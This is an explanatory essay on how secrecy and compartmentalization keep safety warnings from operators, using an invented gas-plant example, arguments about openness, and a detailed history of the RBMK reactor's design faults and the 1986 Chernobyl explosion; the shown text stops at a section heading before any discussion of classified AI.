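# Compartmentalization's cost to safety, from the RBMK reactor flaws to classified AI

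## What secrecy does to safety information

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing secret work so that participants, even those with security clearances, learn only what officials judge necessary for their jobs. Armed forces, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies rely on it to limit how much any one spy or leaker can give away. But the same restrictions can keep knowledge of a machine's fault from the engineer who would have repaired it or the operator who works next to it.

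The 1986 explosion of a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl is the best-known disaster that people have blamed on this side effect of secrecy. The concern has returned with artificial intelligence, because the US government now tests some AI models under classified rules and some people have proposed building advanced AI in a secret government programme. It is hard to tell whether secrecy is to blame in a given case, because people also miss faults in open industries.

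### Classification, compartments and need to know

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people it has cleared, with penalties for disclosure. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the American rules, and the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees compliance. An official may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also fall within one of the order's listed categories. One category covers the vulnerabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure, so a weakness in a plant can qualify for classification.

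Under the order, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know to see any of this information. A need to know means that the person's task must require the specific information. Being exposed to a danger doesn't count, so a family living downwind of a secret plant does not qualify, even if the plant is polluting its air, because the family performs no governmental function.

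Compartments apply the same rule to whole groups of information. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a compartment as an unranked grouping that cuts across the three ranked classification levels and controls access more finely. The American "special access program" is a strict form of compartment, which a few senior officials may create when the threat to particular information is exceptional. The head of the agency can limit access even within the oversight office to that office's director and one colleague. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) gives two reasons an agency would keep secrets from its own cleared staff: foreign agents may already be inside, and leakers have released large collections of documents without understanding the harm they might do.

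Commercial confidentiality differs from government classification. A company keeps a formula or test result secret for business reasons and can lift the restriction whenever it likes. Under the American classification order, information can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or commissioned it, and officials may not classify anything to restrain competition.

Officials also hide information simply because it is embarrassing. The order prohibits classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), calls overclassification rampant and accuses administrations of both parties of exploiting it. In a cruder Soviet example, which Harrison (2017) reports from the archives in *Secrecy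 and State Capacity*, officials in civilian ministries in the 1930s kept slush funds away from auditors by labelling them "secret". An auditor can't tell from the label why something was made secret, and a single document may well contain both a real military secret and evidence of somebody's blunder.

### Four routes by which people catch faults

Designers know from calculation and testing how a machine behaves outside its normal range, and they pass this on to operators in manuals, training and operating limits. The reason for a limit matters as much as the number, because an operator who knows why the limit exists also knows when it would be reckless to exceed it.

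If a pump fails at one plant, every plant with the same pump should hear about it before its own fails. Engineers call the routine for sharing such information "operating experience feedback". It also lets plants learn from near misses at other sites.

Outside experts can check a project's work without their careers depending on the design, and they bring knowledge that its staff may lack. In a secret programme, the only outsiders who can do this are cleared reviewers, experts to whom the government gives legal access for the review.

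Finally, insiders raise alarms. Someone notices a problem and tells a supervisor, and if the supervisor does nothing, goes to an inspector, a legislator or a newspaper.

The published evidence on the effects of secrecy is mostly about scientific work in general. In *Security Classification of Information*, a guide for people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy, Quist notes that scientists learn a great deal from informal talk. Need-to-know rules can prevent a scientist from discussing a problem fully with a colleague in the same organisation who holds the same clearance. Classified reports also reach few readers, perhaps none of them experts in the field. Quist concludes that such reports may contain more errors than open ones, and counts inadequate peer review among the most expensive consequences of classification. The support for this is largely the opinion of experienced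 people. Nobody seems to have counted the errors, which would be difficult because so few experts see the reports.

### An invented example

Suppose a defence ministry runs two secret plants that fill identical steel vessels with a reactive gas. Each vessel has a relief valve that should open if the pressure gets too high. Late in testing, the design office finds that the valve sticks when gas flows in faster than forty litres a minute. The test report also describes the weapon the vessels will go into, which plant staff have no need to know about, so the office sends the plants only one line for the manual: "Fill at no more than forty litres a minute." Operators assume the limit is meant to reduce wear on the pump, and in a busy month they exceed it.

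A valve sticks at North. An operator sees the gauge climbing, shuts off the pump by hand and sends the ministry an accurate report. Nobody at North knows that South exists. The only official who handles reports from both plants is a production planner, who reads about a stuck valve and a new part and files the report.

The ministry also brings in a cleared reviewer to judge whether the vessels are strong enough. She asks how fast the plants fill them. The security officer won't tell her, because filling rates would reveal output and don't affect the strength of the steel. She correctly certifies that the steel is strong enough.

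A technician at South notices that a valve is slow to open. Her supervisor finds nothing about slow valves in the manual and wants to ask the designers, but doesn't know who they are. The ordinary factory inspector has no clearance, and a vessel bursts some weeks later.

Each official applied need-to-know sensibly to the facts in front of him, without lying or hiding anything out of shame. But the rule works only if the person applying it understands both the secret and the other person's job, and compartments make such people rare. The technician could not ask for the test report because she did not know it existed.

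The safeguards in the American order would not have helped in the example. An agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance when there is an imminent threat to life, but somebody must first recognise the threat, and nobody had enough information to do so. Staff who hold classified information may challenge its status, with protection from retribution, but the weapon and the filling rates were properly classified, so a challenge would have confirmed their status.

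### What secrecy buys

Secrecy can still be sensible. It protects first against theft, since a rival who cannot read a design has to work it out, which takes time. Quist recounts that in early 1940 a few American scientists stopped publishing their results on nuclear fission because they feared publication would help Germany develop an atomic weapon. They kept circulating the results among American researchers in the field, and Quist thinks the restraint probably served national security. The gain is usually temporary because others can make the same discovery independently. In the spring of 1939, three groups in three countries measured, within weeks of one another, how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases.

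Some knowledge is also dangerous because people can misuse it, most obviously the design of nuclear weapons. Fault reports can be dangerous for the same reason. A description of how a relief valve fails is also a guide to making it fail, so publishing it before every site has a new valve may endanger the people it is meant to protect.

The remaining benefit of secrecy is that it makes countermeasures harder. A submarine is safe while its position is secret. A missile's decoys work only while the defender cannot tell them from warheads, and knowing the decoys' design would make it much easier to tell them apart.

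Most of these benefits come from keeping information from adversaries, so they would remain if South's operators learned why the valve sticks. The exception is protection against infiltration, since each additional person who knows might be a spy. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers openness about source code, capabilities and safety techniques separately, and a gas plant could likewise distinguish the information it needs to protect from the rest.

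### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

*The Weapon of Openness* (1989), by the Dartmouth engineering professor Arthur Kantrowitz, makes the classic argument that secrecy harms the side that uses it. Its title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought openness was a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz uses "openness" to mean public access to the information that public decisions require. He grants that openness also strengthens adversaries, and he accepts secrecy for submarine positions and decoy designs. He argues that, on balance, secrecy does its user more harm than good in a long peacetime rivalry over military technology.

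He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. Secrecy hampers trial because new ideas rarely win acceptance inside a hierarchy, and their inventors usually have to find supporters outside it first. He also distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons of prestige, politics or money to keep. A basic flaw in a state's flagship machine is an extreme example of a cherished error. In open science, critics fight such errors in meetings and journals, but in a secret project the fight becomes a political battle in scientific jargon, and the stronger party wins.

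Kantrowitz next argues that the habit of using secrecy to shield failure spreads slowly, as staff see colleagues do it without consequence. A new organisation that recruits people with open habits can therefore work well in secret for a while, which is how he explains the scientific successes of the Second World War. A committee that advised on declassifying the atomic bomb project's science in 1945 had reached a similar view. Quist quotes its opinion that tight control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country disastrously perhaps twenty years on.

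Kantrowitz gives few cases, and he admits that researchers like himself start with a bias towards openness. His neatest piece of evidence is an inference from an objection to open research on codes. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, objected that a handful of mathematicians might alert other countries that their codes were insecure. The objection holds only if those countries' secret services would miss what a few people working in the open would find. Kantrowitz asks why America's secret service should be any different.

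The main reply is that secret organisations have produced remarkable things, and that secrecy may be part of the reason. Joseph and Poznansky model an agency with a researcher and a manager. Whoever authorises a controversial step bears its full political cost, and the other bears only a fraction *x* of it. A pilot study costs *k* and deployment costs *c*. The pilot has a chance *λ* of going well enough to justify deployment, in which case the expected benefit is *B*. In an open agency the manager must approve the pilot, and he refuses when *λ*(*B* − *c*) is less than *k*. In a secret one the researcher can run it without asking, and she does so when *λ*(*B* − *xc*) is greater than *k*, because he will bear most of the cost of deployment. If *λ* = 0.2, *B* = 10, *c* = 6, *x* = 0.25 and *k* = 1, the manager expects 0.8 from a pilot that costs 1 and refuses, while the researcher expects 1.7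 and goes ahead. Joseph and Poznansky use this mechanism to explain the origins of both the CORONA reconnaissance satellite and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control.

This is a good answer about innovation, but its implications for safety are rather alarming. In the model, a manager who could watch the researcher perfectly and at no cost still prefers not to look, because he would then have to stop the work. On the figures above, he gains 0.55 by staying ignorant and nothing by finding out. He can rely on the researcher's report only if she would suffer enough herself from a bad deployment. In practice, according to the historian Matthew Connelly in *How US Intelligence Agencies Hid Their Most Shameful Experiments*, secrecy protected the people involved from embarrassment or prosecution and made it much harder to vet their experimental protocols.

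The Soviet archives are the closest thing to a test of the claim that secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts, and they show heavy costs. In Soviet Lithuania, Harrison finds, at least a third of the security police's archived paperwork from 1954 to 1982 tracked other secret paperwork, though he warns that the archive may not be typical. The 1948 instructions for handling "secret" documents were themselves "top secret", so officials with only the lower clearance could not read the rules they had to follow. Soviet leaders under Mikhail Gorbachev found that nobody knew how much the country spent on defence when they asked for the figure.

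Only in the defence budget does the harm seem to have grown with time, as the published figures drifted further from the truth. Defence managers withheld cost data from military buyers in the 1930s, and press reports suggest that they were doing much the same half a century later, which looks more like constant harm than worsening harm. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* describes a tradeoff that depends on the amount of secrecy. More secrecy made the regime more secure, but past a certain point it eroded what the state could do. If Kantrowitz is right that the harm grows with time, a secret programme should be short, but if the harm depends on the amount of secrecy, a programme could last a long time provided that it stayed narrow. The evidence seems stronger for amount than for time, and Kantrowitz's version is hard to test because he never says how long the good years last.

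### Questions to put to each case

Anyone who blames secrecy for an accident must first establish who knew about the fault. An institute can own a test report that none of its current staff has read, and an operator can see a symptom without understanding it, but neither counts as knowing about the fault.

Here, the people who needed to know about a fault are those who could have corrected it and those it could hurt, whether or not any official would have granted them access. The legal meaning of "need to know" is too narrow for this purpose.

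When a safety warning doesn't get through, the cause may be classification or a compartment, but it may also be a commercial interest, a frightened manager, or the lack of any routine for passing warnings on. A useful check is to ask whether the warning would have got through if the same managers had run the same project without classification.

The last question is what would have happened if somebody had told them. This is easy to answer at South, where the operators could have turned down the pump. It is much harder to answer where the people in danger had no authority to stop the machine, or where their superiors already knew about the fault and had decided to accept it.

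## The RBMK reactor's design faults and the explosion at Chernobyl

Judging who needed to know about the faults in the Chernobyl reactor requires understanding the faults, which takes some physics. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type whose Russian initials stand for "high-power channel-type reactor". Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Chernobyl Accident* corrects the advisers' 1986 report and reprints two Soviet investigations. N. A. Shteynberg chaired one for the state safety regulator, and A. A. Abagyan chaired the other, whose members came mostly from the nuclear institutes.

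### How the reactor works

A nucleus of uranium-235 can split when it absorbs a neutron, and the split releases heat and two or three new neutrons. The power stays constant when, on average, exactly one neutron from each split goes on to split another nucleus. New neutrons travel too fast to split nuclei efficiently, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons as they bounce off its atoms. It also needs a coolant to carry away the heat.

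Most Western power reactors use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator, so if they lose their water, they also lose their moderator and the chain reaction dies away. The RBMK uses water only as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it turns to steam in an RBMK, the graphite stays in place and more neutrons survive to split uranium.

The core of Chernobyl's Unit 4 was a cylinder of graphite blocks 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across, with about 1,660 vertical metal tubes that held the uranium fuel. Pumps drove water up through the tubes, where part of it boiled, and the steam turned two turbines. At full power the core produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, from which the turbines made about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods containing boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons strongly. They withdrew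 rods to raise the power and inserted them to lower it. A "scram" is the emergency insertion of the rods to stop the reaction.

Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from steady. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before, the reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. It is zero at constant power and positive when the reaction is growing. If 1,000 neutrons lead to 1,001 in the next generation, the reactivity is about 0.001.

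In a graphite reactor, a neutron takes only about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, so a reactivity of 0.001 would double the power in 0.7 seconds if no neutrons were delayed. Reactors are controllable because the fragments of split nuclei release a few neutrons late, about ten seconds after fission on average. The fraction of neutrons that are delayed, written β, is about 0.005 in a well-used RBMK core, or one in 200. At a reactivity of 0.001, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, so the power takes roughly half a minute to double.

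If the reactivity reaches β, the neutrons released at the moment of fission can sustain the chain reaction without the delayed neutrons. With slightly more reactivity, the power can multiply many times over in a second.

### The void coefficient

Engineers call steam bubbles in the coolant "voids". The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when steam replaces water in one per cent of the coolant's volume. The IAEA reports post-accident calculations that put it at −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a core of fresh fuel. In steady running, when staff replace the fuel a little at a time, it was between +2.0 and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Losing all the coolant in that state would add 4 to 5β of reactivity.

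The value of β follows from these figures. A change of 100 per cent, at 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for each per cent, comes to 0.020 to 0.025. If that equals 4 to 5β, then β is 0.005. The amount of extra steam that adds one β is therefore:

- 0.005 ÷ 0.00025 = 20 per cent of the coolant volume, at the higher coefficient
- 0.005 ÷ 0.00020 = 25 per cent, at the lower

If steam took over a further 20 to 25 per cent of the coolant volume and nothing else changed, the chain reaction would no longer depend on delayed neutrons. This estimate assumes a linear relationship, which may not hold. The fuel would also heat up, and hot uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which reduces the power. But the design figure for that effect is only 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per degree, so the fuel would have to heat up by about 420°C to cancel one β of reactivity.

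The restraining effects kept the reactor stable enough to run in normal operation at high power, but at low power they could be too weak. David Mosey, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, puts the dangerous region at or below 30 per cent of full power for a core with well-used fuel. Shteynberg's commission could find no pre-accident calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power.

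The void coefficient changed as the core aged. A new core has too much reactivity, so operators filled about 240 of its channels with fixed neutron absorbers and removed them as the fuel burned. With fewer of these absorbers in the core, the water accounted for a larger share of the absorption, so losing it increased reactivity more. At Leningrad's first RBMK, the measured coefficient rose from −0.22β with 211 fixed absorbers in place to +5.1β with 32. Measurements at two Chernobyl reactors gave nearly the same result. Unit 4 had one fixed absorber left when the accident happened.

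According to the IAEA, the design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, both for a new core and in steady running. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Shteynberg's commission that the designers had foreseen a high positive value and accepted it to get more energy out of each load of fuel. The designers' analysis of a burst main pipe may partly explain the discrepancy. They calculated that reactivity would rise to +2β as the water began to boil, then fall below zero as the tubes emptied, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in the 1980s gave +5β for the same event.

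### The positive scram effect

Most control rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging beneath the absorbing section. When an operator raised a rod, the displacer filled the space the absorber had left and kept out water, which would have continued to absorb neutrons. Moving the rod therefore had a larger effect on the reaction. The idea was sensible, but the displacer was shorter than the core.

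When a control rod is fully raised, its absorber sits just above the core. Below the absorber, the core contains 1.25 metres of water, then about 4.5 metres of graphite, then another 1.25 metres of water. As the rod starts to fall, the absorber enters the top of the core, where there are usually few neutrons to absorb. At the same time, the graphite moves into the bottom 1.25 metres and pushes out water that was absorbing neutrons, so the reaction in the lower part of the core speeds up.

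The control rods moved at only 0.4 metres a second because they had to push through water in narrow channels. At that speed, the graphite took about three seconds to fill the space at the bottom, and the whole rod took 18 seconds to go in.

The core's height made this worse, because a change at the bottom of a 7-metre core has only a weak, delayed effect on the top, and the two ends can behave almost like separate reactors. A scram could therefore reduce the reaction in the upper half while starting a runaway in the lower half. The amount of reactivity the rods added depended on where power was concentrated in the core and, above all, on how many rods started from the top.

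### The operating reactivity margin

RBMK operators had to keep watch on the operating reactivity margin, which is the amount of reactivity that the inserted control rods suppress, counted as an equivalent number of standard rods. For example, about a hundred rods that each reach 1.4 metres into the core give a margin of roughly 30. In steady running at full power, the rules called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods. The chief engineer had to authorise anything less than 26, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down.

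A reactor with most of its rods withdrawn is harder to stop, even though more rods are available to insert, because a fully withdrawn rod has to pass through the edge of the core before it absorbs many neutrons, while a partly inserted one starts to work at once. Calculations after the accident found that with a margin of 30 rods, a scram quickly cut reactivity by a large amount. With a margin of 15, which the rules barely allowed, it cut reactivity by less than one β in the first six seconds. With a margin of 7, the scram added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

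A low margin also made the void coefficient more positive, for the same reason that removing the fixed absorbers did. The margin therefore governed both how violently the reactor would react to extra steam and whether the emergency rods could stop it. But the operating instructions presented it as a reserve of rods for keeping the power evenly spread across the core. Staff at Chernobyl and the other plants understood the limits on the margin the same way, according to another article in Nuclear Engineering International, which dates those limits to the aftermath of an accident at Leningrad in 1975.

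Even an operator who knew all this would have struggled to act on it. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process some 4,000 measurements. No alarm sounded and no automatic system shut the reactor down when the margin fell too low. The margin was also a rather poor guide to safety, because the same value can come from very different arrangements of rods, some much safer than others.

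### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance, and engineers had planned a test for the last hours before the shutdown. If a plant loses its outside electricity, the pumps need another source of power until the emergency generators start. The designers had proposed using the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after the steam stops. Earlier attempts at Chernobyl had failed because the voltage dropped too soon, and the engineers wanted to try new regulators.

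At 01:06 on 25 April the operators began to reduce the power, with a margin of 31 rods, and by 03:47 they had halved the power. Xenon-135, a gas that forms over several hours from fission products and strongly absorbs neutrons, then began to accumulate. At constant power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms, but after a reduction it builds up and operators have to withdraw rods to compensate. At 07:10 the computer calculated a margin of 13.2 rods, below the level that required shutdown, but the crew kept the reactor running. They had noted in the log that the program was leaving out twelve of the rods, so nobody had a reliable figure for the margin.

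In the afternoon the regional grid controller asked for the reactor's electricity, and the plant stayed at half power until 23:10. By then neutrons had destroyed much of the xenon and the margin was back up to 26. A new shift came on at midnight.

The plan was to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. At 00:28, as the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, the power fell to 30 megawatts. The 1986 Soviet account blamed an operator for this, but later investigators could not find the cause. Xenon built up quickly at such low power, and the crew withdrew more and more rods to raise the power again. At about 01:03 they managed to hold it at 200 megawatts, 6 per cent of full power. They decided to run the test at that level, which no rule forbade.

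Below 10 per cent of full power, the detectors inside the core were not used to control it. The operators had to rely on detectors outside the core, which were all at its mid-height and could not show how power differed between the top and bottom. Later calculations showed that the power had peaked both high and low in the core, with xenon suppressing the reaction in between.

At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators started the two spare pumps, as the test programme required, so that all eight were running. The extra flow left very little steam in the core, and the additional water absorbed neutrons, so more control rods had to come out. The water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling point. With so little steam in the core and the water so close to boiling, a small rise in power would have produced a great deal of steam near the bottom.

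At 01:22:30 the plant computer saved its readings on magnetic tape. The operators never saw a figure for the margin at that time, but staff at Smolensk, another RBMK plant, later calculated it from the tape as 8 rods. Abagyan's group gives 6 to 8.

The crew started the test at 01:23:04 by shutting off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps drew their power from it and began to slow, and over the next 35 seconds the total flow fell by 10 to 15 per cent. Normally the loss of the second turbine would have triggered a scram, but the crew had disabled that signal so they could repeat the test. Disabling it probably made no difference. The IAEA's advisers think the automatic scram might well have destroyed the reactor too, about half a minute sooner.

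At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, but nobody has established why. Will Davis notes in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Chernobyl Through the Mist of Decades* (2016) that the plan had been to trigger this shutdown as the test began, so the operator may have been carrying out that step late.

Nearly all the rods started down from the top. After three seconds, alarms showed that the power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising too fast. After seven seconds, the flow through the four pumps that had not been slowing down dropped by 40 per cent, presumably because pressure in the core was holding back the water. After nine seconds, a sensor detected rising pressure in the space around the tubes, which meant at least one tube had burst, and the rod drives lost power. At 0.4 metres a second, the rods would have travelled 3.6 metres by then. Shteynberg's commission also concluded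 that they jammed about halfway down.

The designers had provided enough venting for the steam from two broken tubes. When more tubes broke, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover over the core, which tore apart the remaining tubes welded to it. All the remaining water could now flash to steam, giving the positive void coefficient its full effect. Mosey cites estimates that the power peaked at between 140 and 400 times its normal maximum. The reaction stopped mainly because the fuel had disintegrated and some of it had blown out of the core. A second explosion followed, most likely of hydrogen from the reaction of hot zirconium with steam. One worker died at once and another within hours, and 29 more people died as an immediate consequence of the accident.

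### What started the runaway

Analysts agree that the void coefficient and the control rods were both dangerous that night, but disagree about which set off the runaway. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, an industry chronology, gives two versions. In one, the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water caused boiling at the bottom of the core, and the power rose uncontrollably as the steam spread and the neutrons burned up xenon. In the other, the falling control rods started the runaway.

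Instrument records suggest that the control rods triggered the explosion. They show no rise in power between the start of the test and the moment the operators pressed the shutdown button, and both Soviet and American simulations found that the slowing pumps had added very little reactivity by then. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the RBMK's physics, compared thirteen proposed explanations with the recorded data, including sabotage, a burst pipe and failing pumps. Only the explanation based on the rods' displacers did not contradict the data. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in the control room that night, also blamed the rods.

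The computer models only partly support this. Abagyan's group describes three detailed models, each from a different institute. In all three, the falling rods raised the power and shifted it to the bottom of the core, but the peak was 3.5 times the starting level in one, about 9 times in another and about 80 times in the third. None reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. The institute that had designed the reactor concluded in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and that something else must have contributed, such as steam entering the core from the pumps.

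Shteynberg's commission rejected that conclusion, partly because nobody had published evidence of another cause and partly because the calculations were so sensitive to initial conditions. In one study, changing the initial distribution of power by 20 per cent raised the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from 5 to 40. This sensitivity is a good reason not to rely on the design institute's negative result, but it also makes a model that predicts the reactor's destruction weaker evidence than it looks.

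Better records might have settled the question. The plant's main recording program sampled many signals every second, but it did not record the power or the reactivity, and it tracked the positions of only nine of the 211 rods. It also stopped three times in the last hour before the accident.

The IAEA's advisers concluded that the scram was "probably a decisive contributory factor". They thought the exact trigger might never be known and hardly mattered, since either fault could have destroyed the reactor. The trigger also seems to matter little when judging what a warning could have achieved. Advice to keep more rods partly inserted would have helped whichever fault came first, because the rods would have made the core less sensitive to steam and the scram more effective.

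### Changes to the other RBMKs

Soviet engineers began modifying the remaining RBMKs within weeks, and seven were still running in Russia at the end of 2025. The table compares the design at the time of the accident with the modified one, as Soviet officials described it to the IAEA.

| | April 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added by losing all the coolant | +4 to 5β | about +1β |
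| Normal operating reactivity margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Margin at which operators must shut down | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Time to insert ordinary rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast-acting rods | none | 24, in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | no limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

Engineers lowered the void coefficient by putting 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core and keeping more control rods inserted. Both measures waste neutrons, so the engineers also raised the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. The IAEA's advisers warned that the benefit of the richer fuel would disappear if plants used it to keep each load in the core longer.

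To counter the positive scram effect, engineers first reset the upper stops so that the rods always reached at least 1.2 metres into the core. Later they fitted rods with a longer absorber and no column of water beneath the graphite. The 24 fast rods fall quickly because their channels are filled with gas, with only a thin film of water on the walls. Engineers also added a display of the operating reactivity margin to control rooms and made it necessary to use two keys to disable the emergency protection.

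The fast shutdown rods remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, about twice what a complete loss of coolant would now add. In 1986, with the operating reactivity margin at its legal minimum, a scram removed less than 1β in six seconds, while reactivity could have risen by 5β.

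## Who knew of the RBMK faults before 1986, and what kept the knowledge from the operators

Soviet engineers could start modifying the remaining RBMKs within weeks of the explosion because most of the ideas predated it. Shteynberg's commission found that engineers had already proposed longer absorbers, a separate fast shutdown system and several other repairs. The operators at Chernobyl knew almost nothing of the dangers these proposals were meant to address, for reasons that differ from one warning to the next.

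### Two ministries

The RBMK came from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme and had a dull name to deter curiosity. The design institute NIKIET was the reactor's chief designer, and the Kurchatov Institute was its "scientific manager". The ministry also operated the first RBMK plant, at Leningrad.

Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Energy, so news of a fault that the weapons ministry's scientists had found had to pass from one bureaucracy to another before it could reach the control room. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Soviet leadership on 3 July 1986 that he was a specialist in thermal power and his chief engineer in electrical power. The notes of that meeting, in the CC CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), were themselves top secret.

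### The Leningrad accident of 1975

The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975 at Leningrad's Unit 1. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs it largely from memoirs, mainly those of Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on the shift. The crew had reduced the reactor to half power to take one of its two turbines out of service. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the protection system shut the reactor down. Xenon began to build up in the core, and unless the crew restarted quickly, it would keep them from reaching full power for a day or two.

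They withdrew nearly all the control rods. Power recovered in one part of the core while xenon still suppressed the reaction in the rest, and the operator raised the power so fast that the fuel in the active part overheated. A fuel channel burst, and he shut the reactor down. Workers later removed almost a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

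The Leningrad reactor had been in much the same condition as Unit 4 in 1986, with xenon building up after a power reduction and hardly any control rods in the core. Abakumov does not think the Leningrad accident could have ended in an explosion, because the graphite on the rods could not have produced enough extra steam there. But an honest account of the accident would have taught operators at other plants that a low operating reactivity margin was dangerous.

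The Ministry of Medium Machine Building investigated the accident at its own Leningrad plant, and the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the burst channel. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing because the ministry's own experts had responded to the accident by recommending changes to the reactor's design. The Ministry of Energy was preparing to start RBMKs at Kursk and Chernobyl, but according to Yusov and colleagues, its staff could neither join the inquiry nor read its papers. Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time. He went to the control room the next day but could not read the shift supervisor's log, because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with Energy Ministry employees. That same day, before the inquiry had been set up, the Soviet government approved the design of Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4.

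Nobody has published the inquiry's conclusions, and Digges writes in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that the details are still classified. Accounts differ on whether anyone warned the people living nearby. Digges mentions radio and television announcements telling them to stay indoors, while Yusov and colleagues write that the plant released the radioactivity without notice. The second account seems more consistent with how the ministry usually acted.

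Bryukhanov told the Politburo that Chernobyl had not known about the Leningrad accident. He had good reason to plead ignorance, but Shteynberg's commission also concluded that the people in charge of running RBMKs never learned the accident's real causes. However, Borets, who worked at Chernobyl until the early 1980s and was a shift supervisor for a time, knew that something had gone badly wrong at Leningrad, even if he had been unable to get the official explanation.

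Some of the remedy reached Chernobyl. After the accident, the designers added control rods, introduced automatic control of separate zones of the core, and set the minimum operating reactivity margin at 15 rods. The operating instructions included this limit, but Bryukhanov admitted to the Politburo that he had not known the reason for it. Chernobyl's operators were in the same position as those at the invented gas plant, who knew the filling limit but thought it protected the pump.

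### Criticism inside the institutes

In May 1976, as the weapons ministry considered its response to the Leningrad accident, the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional emergency shutdown system, fast enough to counter the reactivity that steam would add if a pipe burst. The ministry's commission asked NIKIET to quickly review the calculations with the institute. No RBMK had such a system until after the Chernobyl accident.

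NIKIET seems to have suspected the positive scram effect early too. In February 1977 it proposed that a scram also insert the short rods that enter the core from below, to offset the reactivity that the other rods would add. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, never received the change. The reactor's 1965 draft design had specified absorbers and displacers as long as the core, which would have left no column of water for the graphite to push out, but later versions had shorter ones.

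In 1980 NIKIET studied reactivity at Chernobyl. It found that a low operating reactivity margin made the void coefficient more positive and that high coolant flow made the reactor less stable. It also found that at low power the reaction in one part of the core could become more than ten times as intense as the average. All three conditions were present in Unit 4 on the night it exploded. Safety analysts used the study when they planned Chernobyl's third pair of reactors, but nobody used it to advise the operators of the existing ones.

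How much the designers understood is unclear. Shteynberg's commission believed the designers knew about the faults but never calculated how bad the consequences might be. Soviet computers were outdated, and three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. In December 1984 a national council on nuclear power approved proposals to bring existing RBMKs closer to the safety rules, but its experts overlooked some of the features that destroyed Unit 4 sixteen months later. This oversight looks more like complacency than concealment. Still, Valery Legasov, the scientist who would soon lead the Soviet delegation to Vienna, told the Politburo that the RBMK's weak spot had been common knowledge for fifteen years.

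### The rod measurements of 1983

Engineers discovered the positive scram effect through tests in November and December 1983, during the start-up of Unit 1 at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. The commissions supervising the start-ups recommended redesigning the rods and limiting how far operators could withdraw them.

In a letter of 23 December, the Kurchatov Institute described how this could happen. If a reactor dropped to half power, xenon would reduce the margin and distort the power distribution, and a scram might then add reactivity. The institute thought a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. On 2 February 1984, NIKIET wrote to other organisations and all the RBMK plants that it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core.

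Secrecy did not stop this letter, but NIKIET neither redesigned the rods nor imposed the limit. The operating instructions for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4, dated 1984, did not include the limit or explain that the margin determined whether a scram would work. The plants could do little on their own, because the designers and the Kurchatov Institute had to approve any important decision. The IAEA's advisers mention a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. It is unclear who at Chernobyl read the letter.

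The proposed limit was also rather weak. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have met it with a margin of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15. The Kurchatov Institute's proposals went further and included redesigning the rods and carefully analyzing possible accidents. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the disaster.

### Chernobyl's own record

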